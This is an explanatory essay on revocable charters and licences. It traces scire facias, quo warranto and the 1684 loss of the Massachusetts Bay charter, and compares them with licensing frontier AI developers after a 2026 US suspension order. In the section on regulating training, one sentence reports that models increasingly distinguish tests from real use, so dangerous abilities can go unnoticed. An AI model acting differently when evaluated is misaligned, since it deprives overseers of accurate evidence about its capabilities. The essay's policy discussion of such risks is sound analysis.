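# Revocable charters and licences for frontier AI developers: scire facias, the 1684 Massachusetts charter case and modern AI licensing

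## What is a revocable charter or licence?

In 1684 a court in London voided the charter of the Massachusetts Bay Company, the corporation that had governed an English colony in New England for more than fifty years. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic then took two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for all customers.

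A revocable charter or licence is a permission that the state can withdraw before it would otherwise have ended. Taxi drivers, pharmacists and pub landlords all work under permissions that an authority can take away if they break the terms. Some governments and campaigners want the same to apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The royal charter is an older and less familiar form of revocable permission, and in one respect a much stronger one, because it could create the organisation that held it.

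### Charters, letters patent and corporations

In seventeenth-century England, anyone could start a company without permission, since a company was basically any group of people who partnered for a common goal (Bowie 2018, *Corporate America*). But a group that wanted something only the Crown could give, such as the right to settle land that the Crown claimed in North America, needed the Crown's written permission. The usual document was a charter, a formal grant from a sovereign or state that creates a corporation or gives it powers, usually on stated terms.

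The Crown made the grant by letters patent, which were open letters under the Great Seal, the monarch's official seal, addressed "To all to whom these presents shall come". The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Royal grants in letters patent* shows that the Crown also used them for offices, pardons, leases, market rights and patents for inventions, among other things. Medieval clerks had used a separate, grander form, the charter proper, for the most solemn grants. That form died out early in the reign of Henry VIII, and every later grant under the Great Seal took the form of letters patent. The Massachusetts charter of 1629 was therefore, strictly speaking, letters patent, and its text, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Charter of Massachusetts Bay*, uses that name. Historians call it a charter anyway, and for most purposes the difference doesn't matter.

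A company with a charter was a corporation, which the law treated as a person separate from its members. It could own land, sue and be sued, and continue after all its founders had died. Sir Edward Coke, a leading English jurist, called the corporation "invisible" and "immortal" in his report of the *Case of Sutton's Hospital* (1612), a dispute over whether a new charity legally existed.

Smith (2022), in *Rethinking the History of Corporate Law and Social Responsibility*, argues that the lawyers in the hospital's case had in mind an incorporated town like Maidstone in Kent, with power to make by-laws, rather than a modern business. Much of their argument was about government. The hospital's opponents said that it had no residents, so its governors had nobody to govern and there was no corporation. Most of the judges replied that a government in prospect was enough. Smith found this in three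 manuscript reports of the case. Coke's printed version left out a good deal, and Coke was hardly neutral, since he sat as a judge in the case while serving as a governor of the hospital. Smith concludes that people of the time expected even business corporations to serve public purposes, because they saw every corporation as a kind of government.

The Massachusetts charter gave the company the land from three miles north of the Merrimack River to three miles south of Massachusetts Bay, and it set up a government there. The company's members, or freemen, were to elect a governor, a deputy governor and eighteen assistants every year. A general court, or assembly of the company, would meet four times a year and could make laws and set fines and prison terms. The company's officers could "correct, punishe, pardon, governe, and rule" the king's subjects who settled there. The most important limit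 on these powers was that the company's laws must not contradict the laws of England.

Bowie describes the arrangement as a deal in which the king would leave the company alone so long as it kept to the charter's terms. Most charters of the period, including this one, ran "for ever", which meant only that the grant had no end date. A holder who broke the deal could still face forfeiture, the loss of a right as the penalty for abusing it or breaking its conditions.

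### What a licence does

A licence is official permission to do something that is forbidden without it. In *Thomas v Sorrell*, an English case from the 1670s about whether a tavern-keeper had sold wine unlawfully, Chief Justice Vaughan said that a licence transfers no property in anything and "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful".

Vaughan's definition implies that a licence makes sense only where the law otherwise prohibits the activity. If anyone may sell wine, revoking a permit to sell it changes nothing. A state that wants a revocable licence for frontier AI must therefore first forbid people to train or deploy such models without one. The June 2026 letter was instead an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic had held no general licence to operate them that anyone could have revoked.

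The other consequence is that the holder of a licence survives losing it. A doctor who loses a medical licence is still a person with property, and an AI developer that lost its licence would still be a company with staff, buildings, money and other products. The Massachusetts Bay Company had nothing left without its charter, because that one document had made it a legal person, given it land and let it govern. In October 1685 James II described the colony's government as "now in our hands", in a commission that appears in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Commissions of the President of the Council for New England*.

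So the penalty in 1684 was far heavier than withdrawing a permit would be, which weakens the comparison. The difference is smaller for a developer whose whole income comes from frontier models, because it might not survive long after losing permission to run them, whatever its legal status.

### Five ways to lose a permission

People tend to say "revoked" for several quite different events:

- Revocation withdraws a charter or licence for good, before it would have ended. A council takes away a pub's alcohol licence because the landlord keeps serving children.
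- Suspension withdraws a licence for a time, with the possibility of return. A driver loses the right to drive for six months and then gets it back.
- Non-renewal lets a fixed-term licence run out. A market trader's one-year permit expires in December and the council doesn't issue another.
- Recall pulls back a product and leaves its maker in business. A carmaker calls in every car of one model to replace the brakes, and goes on selling the others.
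- Amendment changes the terms while the licence stays in force. A bar that used to close at two in the morning must now close at eleven.

The choice among these determines who has to act. To end a charter that runs for ever, the Crown must act and find a reason that will withstand challenge. When a grant has a fixed term, the holder must ask for an extension. An early example is the East India Company's charter of 1600, which Bowie notes expired after fifteen years. Amendment is the least conspicuous of the five but can be as severe as any of them, since a bar that may open for only one hour a week has a licence in name only.

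Labels also get mixed up in practice. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so the effect was closer to an eighteen-day suspension.

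### Training, deployment and model weights

A frontier AI model is a large piece of software that learns its abilities from examples instead of being programmed line by line. Its core is a network of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength called a weight. During training, developers feed the network examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its mistakes. After billions or trillions of examples, the network can write, translate or program. The trained weights are numbers stored in a set of files, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model.

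Training uses a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised chips, often measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). The first stage, pre-training, keeps tens or hundreds of thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and test it between rounds until it does what they want. Post-training needs less compute, but it accounts for a growing share of recent improvement, as does letting a model work longer on each question. A licence that covered only pre-training would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable.

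Deployment means putting the trained model to use. The developer usually first builds it into a product with a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and tools such as a web browser. It can deploy the product externally, to customers, or internally, to its own staff. Outsiders know very little about internal use. Most customers of the big developers send requests over the internet to computers the developer controls and never receive the model's weights, which is why Anthropic could cut off every customer at once.

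Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". Users can also strip out their safeguards more easily. The state can order the developer to stop distributing the files, but copies already on other people's computers will keep working.

### Why a government might want to stop either activity

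The main worry with deployment is misuse. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Models can also give information about making biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. If a safeguard proves weak after release, a government may want the product off the market until it is fixed.

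The argument for extending licences to training starts from the fact that tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in the world. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Some researchers fear a loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A ban on sales does little to prevent this if the developer keeps running the model on its own machines, and it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the weights from using them. Stopping a dangerous model's training before it is finished is the surest way to keep its weights out of the world.

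Stopping a training run has drawbacks, however. The state must act before anyone knows what the model can do, so it gives up the benefits along with the danger. Stopping runs may also prevent less than it seems to, because many projects depend less than they used to on one huge, conspicuous site. Developers can now spread training across several data centres or train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), although distillation can't by itself surpass the best existing model.

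AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. A revocable licence is a partial solution, since the state can grant permission now and withdraw it later. Revocation works for a model on the developer's own computers, but not for one that thousands of people have downloaded. Somebody also still has to decide, quite possibly on thin evidence, that the danger is real enough to revoke the licence.

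The power itself is less controversial than one might expect. While protesting against the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it does so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The harder disagreements are about how the state uses the power, and they were much the same for a colonial charter. People disagree about whether a court, a regulator or a minister should decide to revoke permission, and what proof should be required if the worst harm hasn't happened yet. They also disagree about how much warning to give, since a summons took weeks to reach Boston by ship, while a model can do damage in an afternoon. Finally, there is the problem of who can enforce the decision when the colony's own officers or the company's own engineers must carry it out.

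## How did a writ of scire facias annul a royal grant?

Unless the holder agreed to give a charter back, the Crown normally had to go to court to annul it, usually by a writ of scire facias. This written order, based on an official record, required the holder to show why the court should not annul the grant. The name is Latin for "cause to know", because the sheriff had to notify the holder of the case.

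### From old debts to royal grants

The writ began as a way to help people who had won a lawsuit but hadn't collected. In medieval England, the winner of a money claim had a year and a day to enforce it. After that, the law presumed that the loser had paid or the winner had forgiven the debt, and the winner had to sue again. Chapter 45 of the Statute of Westminster II (1285) let the winner ask for a scire facias instead. The debtor could then come to court and prove payment, but had to pay if he had no answer. Reference works often date the writ itself to 1285, but *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912) says courts already allowed it for judgments about land. The statute extended it to other claims.

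Chancery, the department that issued documents under the Great Seal and also served as a court, copied royal grants onto its rolls, a step called enrolment. An enrolled grant was an official record, like a judgment, so the Crown could use scire facias against it too. By the fourteenth century it was using the writ against grants of tolls and markets. *Rex & Regina v Kempe* (2017), a set of old law reports and state papers on a legal-history blog, includes a case from 1383 about the king's grant of a manor to William Wauton. The argument against the grant was that an earlier owner had already given the manor by deed to William Chamberlain and another man. At the trial, before the king's council, Chamberlain and an accomplice confessed to forging the deed.

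### Why the Crown needed a judgment

English law treated a record as almost conclusive. Nobody could contradict it with a witness or a private letter, so an enrolled grant stayed in force until a court gave judgment against it, and that judgment also became a record.

How much protection this gave depended on the wording of the grant. If the king gave someone an office "during pleasure", he could end it at any time. Chief Justice Holt said in 1695 that the Crown ought to bring a scire facias to end a grant for life. The holder usually kept the grant during the case. In 1685 a group of judges advised the House of Lords that where the Crown relied on the grant itself, the king could not seize anything until a court had tried the alleged defect. He could seize at once only if an official inquiry had already put a forfeiture on record. Anthropic had no such protection in June 2026, when it took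 its models offline before any hearing.

Because the writ required a record, it could not annul every invalid grant. In the 1860s the governor of South Australia leased out more Crown land than the colony's law allowed. The leases were invalid on their face, but nobody had enrolled them in any court. In *The Queen v Walter Watson Hughes And Edward Stirling* (1865), the Privy Council decided that the leases were therefore not records and that a scire facias could not annul them.

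### What counted as a reason

Coke gave three grounds in the *Fourth Institute*, an account of the English courts. Nearly two centuries later Davies (1816), in *Practical Observations*, the closing notes to a collection of patent cases, gave the same ones:

- The king had granted the same thing to two people. The first holder could sue in the king's name to repeal the later grant, and the king had to allow it.
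- The king had made the grant on a "false suggestion", which basically meant that the applicant had misled him.
- The king had granted something he had no legal power to grant, such as the sole right to practise a trade that people already knew.

False suggestion was the most flexible of these grounds. Davies thought it covered any patent that harmed the community, for example by raising prices. Judges had stretched the idea of deceit before, though not always in scire facias cases. In the *Case of Monopolies* (1602), Edward Darcy held a royal monopoly on playing cards, granted for the stated purpose of serving the public good. According to Sedley (2017), Chief Justice Popham held that the monopoly had only enriched Darcy, so "the Queen was deceived in her grant".

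Davies also listed limits, taken from an eighteenth-century chief justice, because no grant would have been safe if every failed policy had counted as deceit. A false statement did not void a grant if it made no difference to the grant. Nor did the king's own mistake, as opposed to a lie by the applicant. If the document said that the king acted from "certain knowledge and mere motion", meaning on his own initiative, the court would read the grant in the holder's favour. Those words were standard in patents for inventions.

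All of Coke's grounds concern how the king came to make the grant. None covers a holder who got a charter honestly and then misbehaved, which is the usual reason regulators revoke licences today. Lawyers nevertheless accepted forfeiture as a reason for the writ. The judges of 1685 discussed it as settled law, and by 1853 counsel for a chartered company conceded that a breach of condition was enough. The Crown's complaints against Massachusetts in 1684 concerned misconduct after the grant.

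Abuse of a grant was harder to define than breach of a written condition. In 1732 Robert Hamblin had a patent for a way of distinguishing coastal lights from one another, and was using it to put up new lights. The king's law officers called this an abuse of the grant. They also said that his project might harm trade and navigation, so it's hard to tell whether abuse alone would have been enough. The Privy Council, which advised the king, then revoked the patent without a scire facias.

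### From the Petty Bag to the broken seal

The Petty Bag, an office in Chancery, issued the writ. A private person who wanted to sue in the Crown's name also needed the Attorney-General's permission, called a fiat. The case of Sir Oliver Butler illustrates the steps that followed. Charles II granted him a Tuesday market at Chatham in Kent in March 1679.

Before granting a market, the Crown would order a local inquiry into whether it would hurt anyone. The city of Rochester, which had its own markets on Wednesdays and Fridays, was half a mile from Chatham according to *Scire Facias to Repeal a Patent, involving Demurrer* (2017), or a mile and a half according to Sir Creswell Levinz's report of the same case. The inquiry into Butler's market found that it would hurt no one. But the inquiry took place thirty miles from Rochester, on the same day the order for it was dated, and without the city's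 knowledge. The scire facias set all this out and ordered the sheriff of Kent to warn Butler to appear.

Butler took a risk by demurring instead of denying the facts in the writ. A demurrer admitted the facts but argued that they gave the Crown no case. Lord Chancellor Finch, assisted by two common-law judges, decided against him in early 1680. Butler then took the case to the House of Lords, where his lawyers argued, among other things, that he should now be allowed to dispute the facts. The judges advising the Lords said no, since otherwise any defendant could demur just to cause delay. The Lords upheld the judgment in June 1685, more than five years after Finch's decision. Levinz heard that Butler then went through a new inquiry and got a new patent, because the shipping at Chatham needed a market. So annulment didn't necessarily stop a holder from getting the same grant again by honest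 means.

A defendant who denied the facts got a jury. Thomas Aires denied them when the Crown tried to repeal a grant of fairs at Winster in Derbyshire because, it said, they hurt the Earl of Rutland's fairs four miles away. Chancery had no jury, so it sent the case to the Court of King's Bench, and the jury found that the earl had suffered serious damage. Aires's lawyer objected that the two sets of fairs fell on different days. The Attorney-General replied that this was a question for the jury, and the Crown won in 1717. Coke had thought such a case should go back to Chancery for judgment, but by Aires's time King's Bench gave judgment itself and refused to hear argument on the point.

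After judgment, the holder had to bring the document into Chancery, where the Lord Chancellor cancelled it by tearing off the seal in open court. The winning solicitors in an 1853 case described this procedure in a pamphlet bound into *The Government of India Since 1834*. Chancery also had to cancel the enrolled copy, because its rolls would otherwise still have shown a valid grant.

Scire facias seems to have been a common-law writ, though some historians call it equitable because Chancery is best known for equity, the branch of law in which the Lord Chancellor decided cases on principles of conscience and without a jury. Chancery also had a common-law side, which included the Petty Bag, and scire facias cases used common-law pleadings and juries. Butler challenged the judgment by writ of error, the normal route from a common-law court. The Lords dealt separately with his appeal against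 a Chancery decree, which was before them at the same time. The distinction matters because on the equity side the holder of a grant would have had no right to put disputed facts to a jury.

### When the sheriff found nothing

After trying to deliver the warning, the sheriff sent the court a report called a return. It was either *scire feci* ("I have made it known") or *nihil* ("nothing"), meaning that the sheriff hadn't been able to warn the defendant. Cox, in *Crumbaugh ex rel. Raub v. Otterback* (1892), an American case about a thirty-year-old judgment, quotes an English practice manual on what happened after a nihil. The other side had to take out a second writ, called an alias. If the sheriff returned nihil again and the defendant still didn't appear, the court gave judgment as though the sheriff had delivered the warning. Lawyers once took out both writs together and dated the second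 as if the first had already failed. The courts eventually stopped this by requiring them to wait until the first writ was due back.

The rule's origin is unclear. Goldthwaite looked for it while deciding an Alabama case, *Armstrong v. Dargan & Mays* (1847), and found no clear account. He also cited an English commentator, Williams, who admitted that the rule completely defeated the purpose of giving notice, since the other side could choose whether the defendant heard about the case. As a partial remedy, a defendant who had lost this way could start a fresh proceeding, called *audita querela*, and raise a defence that they would have raised the first time, such as proof that the creditor had released the debt.

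Both American cases are about debts. The rule was harsh but just about defensible there, because the debtor had normally already been through one lawsuit over the same money. The holder of a royal grant might have had no warning. Even so, the Crown's lawyers relied on two nihils in 1684 against a company whose members mostly lived across the Atlantic.

### The searcher of Plymouth

*R v Kempe* (1695) concerned a much smaller grant, the customs post of searcher at Plymouth. According to Lord Raymond's report, Charles II first gave the post to John Martin during pleasure. He then granted it for life to a man named Fryer, starting when Martin died, surrendered it or forfeited it. Fryer later surrendered his grant, and in return the king made a new one in December 1675, giving the post to Henry Kempe for life after Martin, and to William Kempe after Henry. Henry died, and Charles's death in 1685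 automatically ended Martin's tenure. Under the grant, the post now passed to William Kempe, and the Crown, by this time under William and Mary, sued to repeal it.

The Crown's lawyers attacked Fryer's grant. Nobody accused Kempe of lying or of doing the job badly. The lawyers said that Martin had held the post only at the king's pleasure, and that a post held at pleasure can't be surrendered or forfeited. Martin's tenure ended with the king's death, which Fryer's grant didn't mention, so that grant could never have taken effect. The king had therefore got nothing when Fryer gave it back, which meant he had been deceived into making the grant to the Kempes, and that grant was void as well.

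Only two judges were in court, and both sided with Kempe. Sir Samuel Eyre said a grant was void if an applicant's false statement had misled the king, but not if the king had merely got the law wrong in his own words. Here the document had described the earlier grants truthfully, and Charles had plainly wanted Fryer to have the post at some stage, so Eyre thought the court should read the words in a way that gave the grant effect. Holt went further and denied that the king had got the law wrong. He said an officer who served at the king's pleasure could surrender the post, as two recent chief justices had done, or forfeit it, for instance if an official inquiry found that he had committed crimes.

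Kempe beat the Crown because two judges were willing to give a clumsily drafted document a sensible meaning. This is decent evidence that scire facias was a real trial and not a formality. It is weaker evidence for 1684, because by 1695 the Revolution of 1688–89 had changed how much judges had to worry about pleasing the king.

### Scire facias and quo warranto

The Crown could also use quo warranto, a proceeding that requires someone to show by what authority they exercise a power or privilege. From 1278, Edward I sent judges around the country to ask lords by what authority they ran their own courts. By the seventeenth century, the Attorney-General usually began the case with a formal accusation called an information.

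| | Scire facias | Quo warranto |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Chancery, with jury trials in King's Bench | King's Bench |
| Target | The grant | The person or body using the power |
| Burden | The Crown states a defect in the grant, or a breach, and proves it if the holder denies it | The holder proves a right to the power |
| Effect of losing | The court cancels the grant | The court removes the holder or seizes the power for the Crown |

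In practice, scire facias and quo warranto differed most in the burden of proof. A scire facias told the holder to "show cause", but the writ had to state a good reason for repeal, and a holder who denied that reason was entitled to a trial of it. In quo warranto, the Crown could simply ask by what right someone held a privilege, and a defendant who stayed silent or could not produce a document might lose. Quo warranto could also be used against people who claimed a right by long custom and had no grant to cancel. Charles II's lawyers chose it for their case against the City of London in 1683. A licensing system needs an equivalent of scire facias for licence holders who break the terms and an equivalent of quo warranto for people who never had a licence.

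### Patents for inventions

Inventors' patents were also letters patent, so the writ could annul them. In the most famous case, the cotton manufacturer Richard Arkwright lost a patent on carding machinery in 1785. *Legality of Judgments on Scire Facias* (2017) explains that King's Bench held the jury trial and then gave the judgment, a practice the judges approved again in 1846.

Patents for inventions contained a clause that let the king annul them without going to court if at least six members of the Privy Council reported that the patent failed certain tests. In 1775 the Office of Ordnance, which bought the army's guns, discovered that John Wilkinson had patented a method of making iron cannon that its own founders at Woolwich were already using. The Privy Council's papers show that the law officers first tried to get a jury to decide whether the method was new by suggesting that Wilkinson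 sue one of the gun contractors, but he refused. Even by this route, the council took more than four years from the first complaint to void the patent, in June 1779.

Whether this was legal is debatable. An Act of 1641 barred the king and council from deciding disputes over a subject's property, and a patent looks like property because it could pass to the inventor's heirs. The best defence is probably that the inventor had accepted the clause along with the patent. The Patents Act of 1883 abolished scire facias for inventions and let people petition a court instead.

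### A coal company in Borneo

Consent to a clause of this sort was also at issue in *Eastern Archipelago Company v R* (1853), the last important scire facias case. The company had a royal charter to mine coal and trade on Labuan, an island off Borneo. Sir James Brooke, who had been governor of Labuan, told the Attorney-General that the company had got the charter by false statements and had never raised all the capital that the charter required. The directors replied that the Board of Trade had approved their capital in 1848, and that Brooke was a business rival. There was also a dispute over a certificate in the charter, which stated that the company had deposited its founding deed with the Board. The charter made this certificate conclusive, but it seems that nobody had deposited the deed.

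The directors' better argument was that the charter itself set out the only way to revoke it for a breach, which ruled out a scire facias. The charter said that if the company broke a condition, the Crown could revoke it in writing, under the Great Seal or the monarch's signature. According to the directors' report to shareholders, the judges of the first court split equally. The case then went to a court of error, which found for the Crown.

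One appeal judge, answering the directors' argument at length, thought the clause gave the Crown an extra power and took nothing away from anyone else. Even that power was uncertain, because the charter gave no method for establishing whether the company had broken a condition. If the Crown announced a breach, the company could deny it, and the Crown would then need a scire facias. The judge also thought that a charter which did exclude the writ would be illegal, because every Crown grant carried an implied condition that the Crown, or a subject whom the grant harmed, could ask a court to repeal it. The judge knew of no case in which an Attorney-General had refused permission.

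The judge was much less willing to leave foreign policy to the courts. The charter also required the company to obey ministers' directions about its dealings with foreign states. If the Crown solemnly declared that the company had disobeyed and endangered relations with one of them, the judge thought it would be "highly unbecoming" for a jury to decide whether that had happened. Governments still make much the same argument when they act on grounds of national security. The judge's view fits awkwardly with the rest of the opinion, which says that the company could deny a breach and force the Crown to prove it.

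The directors claimed that no subject had ever got this far in trying to repeal a royal charter. That may be true of company charters, though Rochester and the Earl of Rutland had long before used the Crown's name to challenge grants of markets and fairs. Like Butler, the company tried again. In the summer of 1854 The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, announced a petition for a new royal charter for an Eastern Archipelago Company.

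### Could anyone use the writ today?

Parliament abolished scire facias for most purposes from 1948, but it survives for royal charters, at least on paper. The Privy Council's *Frequently Asked Questions on Royal Charters* says that the monarch can't revoke a charter at will. If the holder doesn't consent, Parliament may have to pass an Act. Alternatively, somebody with an interest in the matter could bring a scire facias in the administrative court, the part of the High Court that reviews official decisions. The court could then declare the charter forfeit, but it might decline even if the holder had broken the terms.

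The same page says that the office knows of no charter revoked since the reign of Charles II. This is hard to reconcile with the Eastern Archipelago case, which the page seems to mean when it dates the last scire facias to 1853. Charters can also end without a contest in court. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that a 2017 Act revoked the charters of several research councils when it merged them into a new agency. The Privy Council's *National Citizen Service Trust Surrender of Charter* (2025) records that in July 2025 the king accepted the surrender of a charter from a body that was closing down and declared the charter "revoked and annulled". The contested route through the courts has not been used for more than 170 years, so nobody really knows how a modern judge would handle it.

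## How did the Massachusetts Bay Company lose its charter in 1684?

The Massachusetts Bay Company lost its charter because it did not appear in the Court of Chancery on 23 October 1684. The court gave judgment by default, so no jury heard the evidence and no judge decided whether the company had broken the charter's terms. By then the Crown had been complaining about the company for fifty years, and some of the complaints were well founded.

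### A company that left England

The 1629 charter used mostly standard wording. Bowie found that its drafters had copied entire paragraphs from earlier charters such as the Virginia Company's. The charter limited the company's territory and barred laws that contradicted England's. It also contained less famous limits that mattered later. The company could require only oaths that English law would allow, and its punishments had to follow the practice of other English corporations. Settlers kept "all liberties and immunities" of subjects born in England.

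The company decided that the charter did not stop it from moving, and in August 1629 it voted to transfer its government and the charter itself to New England. The members who emigrated agreed to buy out the others over seven years. After 1630, anyone who wanted to summon the company had to cross the Atlantic, whereas a royal messenger could reach the East India Company's directors in London within a morning.

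At first the company's leaders paid the charter little attention. The board skipped the elections of 1631. When someone asked Governor John Winthrop whether the charter limited his authority, he replied that it gave him whatever power a governor had under English law. He also hid it from the freemen, who were the company's members. They became the first to enforce the charter against the company's government when they read it in April 1634, learned that it entitled them to annual elections and a share in making laws, and voted Winthrop out.

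### The quo warranto of the 1630s

At about the same time, Sir Ferdinando Gorges and Captain John Mason, who claimed land to the north of the colony, asked the Privy Council to bring a quo warranto against the company. The company's leaders decided to delay. They refused to answer letters from England until they got a formal summons, and they ordered fortifications in case the king tried to impose a governor by force. They also began to follow the charter more closely, to give the Crown less to complain about.

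The case ran until 1637 and had no effect in Boston, and England was soon in civil war. By 1676 the Crown's records were so poor that a committee of privy councillors "thought it remarkable" to learn that the case had existed. The company's leaders remembered it much better. Bowie argues that the colonists came to treat the charter almost as scripture because they feared another quo warranto, though they also seem to have learned that delay worked.

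### The commissioners of 1664

While England had no king, the colony behaved much like an independent state. It began coining money in 1652, made newcomers swear loyalty to the "common wealth" of Massachusetts, and hanged Quakers who came back after being banished. When Charles II returned in 1660, he pardoned past offences, including those of "Bodyes corporate". An Act of 1661 protected corporations from losing their charters over anything they had done before his return. If that Act covered a colony, the Crown could rely in 1684 only on what the company had done since 1660 or was still doing.

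The grandchildren of Gorges and Mason asked the king to make an exception for Massachusetts. In 1664 he sent four commissioners to examine the colony's laws, settle its boundaries and hear appeals. Before they arrived, the company's board voted to hide the charter. The worst quarrel was over John Porter, a young man whom the company had banished. A jury had convicted him of threatening to burn down his father's house, among other offences. The commissioners invited him back to Boston so that they could judge whether the company had treated him fairly. Simon Bradstreet, a member of the board, answered that the charter gave the company "full & absolute power" to punish, so nobody could appeal from its courts.

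The commissioners warned that "the Charter which you so much Idolize may be forfeited", but according to Bowie they had trouble naming a clause that the company had definitely broken. The king recalled them in 1666. Before they came, the company had already made small concessions, such as putting the king's name into its oaths and letting people apply for membership if they paid enough tax, which about three per cent of the population did.

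### Edward Randolph

In March 1676 the king chose the lawyer Edward Randolph to carry the two families' latest petitions to Boston. Randolph was not neutral, since his wife's brother had married the sister of Robert Mason, one of the petitioners. When he arrived in June, the governor told him the company could not reply before its September meeting. Randolph also asked about the Navigation Acts, English laws that forced much of the colonies' trade to pass through England. The governor said the charter protected the company from any Act of Parliament that reduced its liberties. Randolph reported home that three frigates off Boston would achieve more in a week than royal orders had in seven years.

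The Mason and Gorges families' interest mattered less after that. The company sent agents to London, where the privy councillors rejected its claims to New Hampshire and Maine. Mason gave up New Hampshire so that the king could govern it, and the younger Gorges sold Maine to the company for £1,250.

Randolph's personal stake grew, however, when he returned in December 1679 as collector of customs for New England, a post he had lobbied for, with a salary of £175 plus commissions. His income depended partly on catching smugglers, but Boston juries acquitted the people he prosecuted. Judges also made him pay court costs, and within months he reported that he was broke. Bradstreet, by then governor, wrote that the company was cooperating but that no juror liked a man who "sought the ruin of the Colony".

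Randolph meanwhile collected evidence for a new quo warranto. In 1682 he wrote that nothing else could "save my life and reform this Government", because, he said, officials were threatening to charge him with treason. The Crown's main witness had his income at stake and, if he was right about the threats, possibly his life. But the company more or less admitted one of his most serious charges when it asked the king's pardon for coining money.

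### Randolph's thirteen charges

British History Online, a digital library, summarises a rough draft of the charges that reached the government on 4 June 1683. The draft has seventeen items. The first is coining money, and another accuses the company of illegally putting several people to death. Eight days later Randolph presented a final version with thirteen articles to the Lords of Trade, the privy councillors responsible for the colonies. The list of grievances had apparently been turned into something more like a legal case. The new version opened with a general claim that the company misused and exceeded its powers, moved coining money down to twelfth, and left out the executions.

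Even so, Randolph, in *Edward Randolph condemns the Massachussetts Bay Company*, still mixed breaches of the charter with complaints about the company's loyalty. The main charges compare with the charter as follows:

| Charge | What the charter did | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Coining money | Gave no power to coin, which English law kept for the king | Yes |
| Taxing people who had no vote | Let the company govern all the settlers | Arguable |
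| Refusing appeals to the king | Gave the company "absolute power" to punish | Probably not |
| Obstructing the Navigation Acts | Barred laws contrary to England's | In part |
| Penalising members of the Church of England | Promised settlers the liberties of English subjects | Arguable, but mainly a political complaint |
| Sheltering two of the men who condemned Charles I | Nothing relevant | No |

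The Attorney-General, Sir Robert Sawyer, had already advised that the company could not raise money from non-members or charge customs on goods from England. Sawyer later prosecuted the company, but his view on taxing non-members was reasonable, since they had never joined the company and had no say in it. The company could reply that its charter had set up a government for the whole colony, and that governments need money.

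The Navigation Acts are harder to classify. Parliament passed them in the 1660s, long after the grant, and the charter restricted the laws the company could make, which isn't quite the same as requiring it to enforce Parliament's. But according to Randolph, the company had set up a naval office in opposition to the king's, and in October 1680 it had ordered royal officers to deposit security before a special court would hear their cases. If he was right, the company had made rules of its own that worked against an English statute.

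The complaint about the Church of England was mainly political. Randolph said that the company forced Anglicans to attend Puritan services under threat of penalties, but English law forced Puritans to attend Anglican services in roughly the same way.

Randolph also accused the company of failing to repeal laws that two of the king's law officers had objected to. Bowie says that by this time it had repealed its ban on Christmas and most of the other laws that the commissioners of 1664 had disliked. Both statements could be true, because the officers and the commissioners may have objected to different laws, but the company had clearly conceded more than Randolph's articles suggest.

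The company had some evidence of its own in an address from the inhabitants, which also reached the government through Randolph on 4 June. It told the king that the charter government had been "abundantly satisfactory to us". The address is weak evidence of what people thought, because the instructions sent with it directed everyone aged sixteen or over to sign a blank sheet, which officials would attach later, and forbade anyone to take a copy. Randolph's draft said that the company had forced some people to sign.

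The Lords of Trade examined the powers of the company's two agents in London and found that they could not agree to changes in the colony's government, which the Crown had wanted to negotiate. The Lords gave this as their reason for recommending a quo warranto on 12 June, though it was not in Randolph's list. The king approved the prosecution the next day and told Randolph to supply the evidence. The king had first ordered a quo warranto in 1681, but a similar case against the City of London had held it up. The Crown won that case on the day the Lords made their recommendation.

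### A writ that arrived too late

The court issued the quo warranto on 27 June 1683, and Randolph carried it to Boston with a royal declaration signed on 26 July. The declaration promised that nobody would lose private property. If the company submitted before the case went further, the king would alter its charter only as far as he thought necessary. Anyone who chose to fight the case had to pay for it themselves, without using the colony's public funds.

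Randolph reached Boston on 26 October, and the governor laid the papers before the General Court on 7 November, according to the Colonial Society of Massachusetts. By then the writ was useless because its return date, the deadline for the sheriff's report, had passed before Randolph could deliver the notice.

Sawyer explained in a letter of 13 May 1684 (British History Online, *America and West Indies*) that the sheriffs of London would not certify that they had summoned the company, mainly because the notice had come too late. They also doubted whether they could act at all, since New England was outside their district and the company owned nothing in the City. A modern licensing law can avoid this problem by requiring every licence holder to name someone in the country to accept legal papers.

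Ten days earlier Sawyer had still hoped to save the case. His memorandum of 3 May proposed making a Mr Humphreys, who held the company's power of attorney in London, produce it in court and answer the charges if he could. Sawyer also wanted an official to correct the sheriffs' reports based on a letter from the governor and magistrates, presumably because the letter proved they had received the papers. If the official refused, the Crown would send a new writ across the Atlantic.

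### Submission or delay

In Boston the General Court had split over the king's offer. Most of the magistrates, who sat with the governor as his assistants, were willing to submit. The deputies, whom the towns elected, refused. The minister Increase Mather reminded the freemen of Boston of Naboth, who in the Bible would not sell his inherited vineyard to a king. The opponents of submission won. Bowie records that the company voted to "spinn out the case to the uttermost" and hired a lawyer to prevent a judgment.

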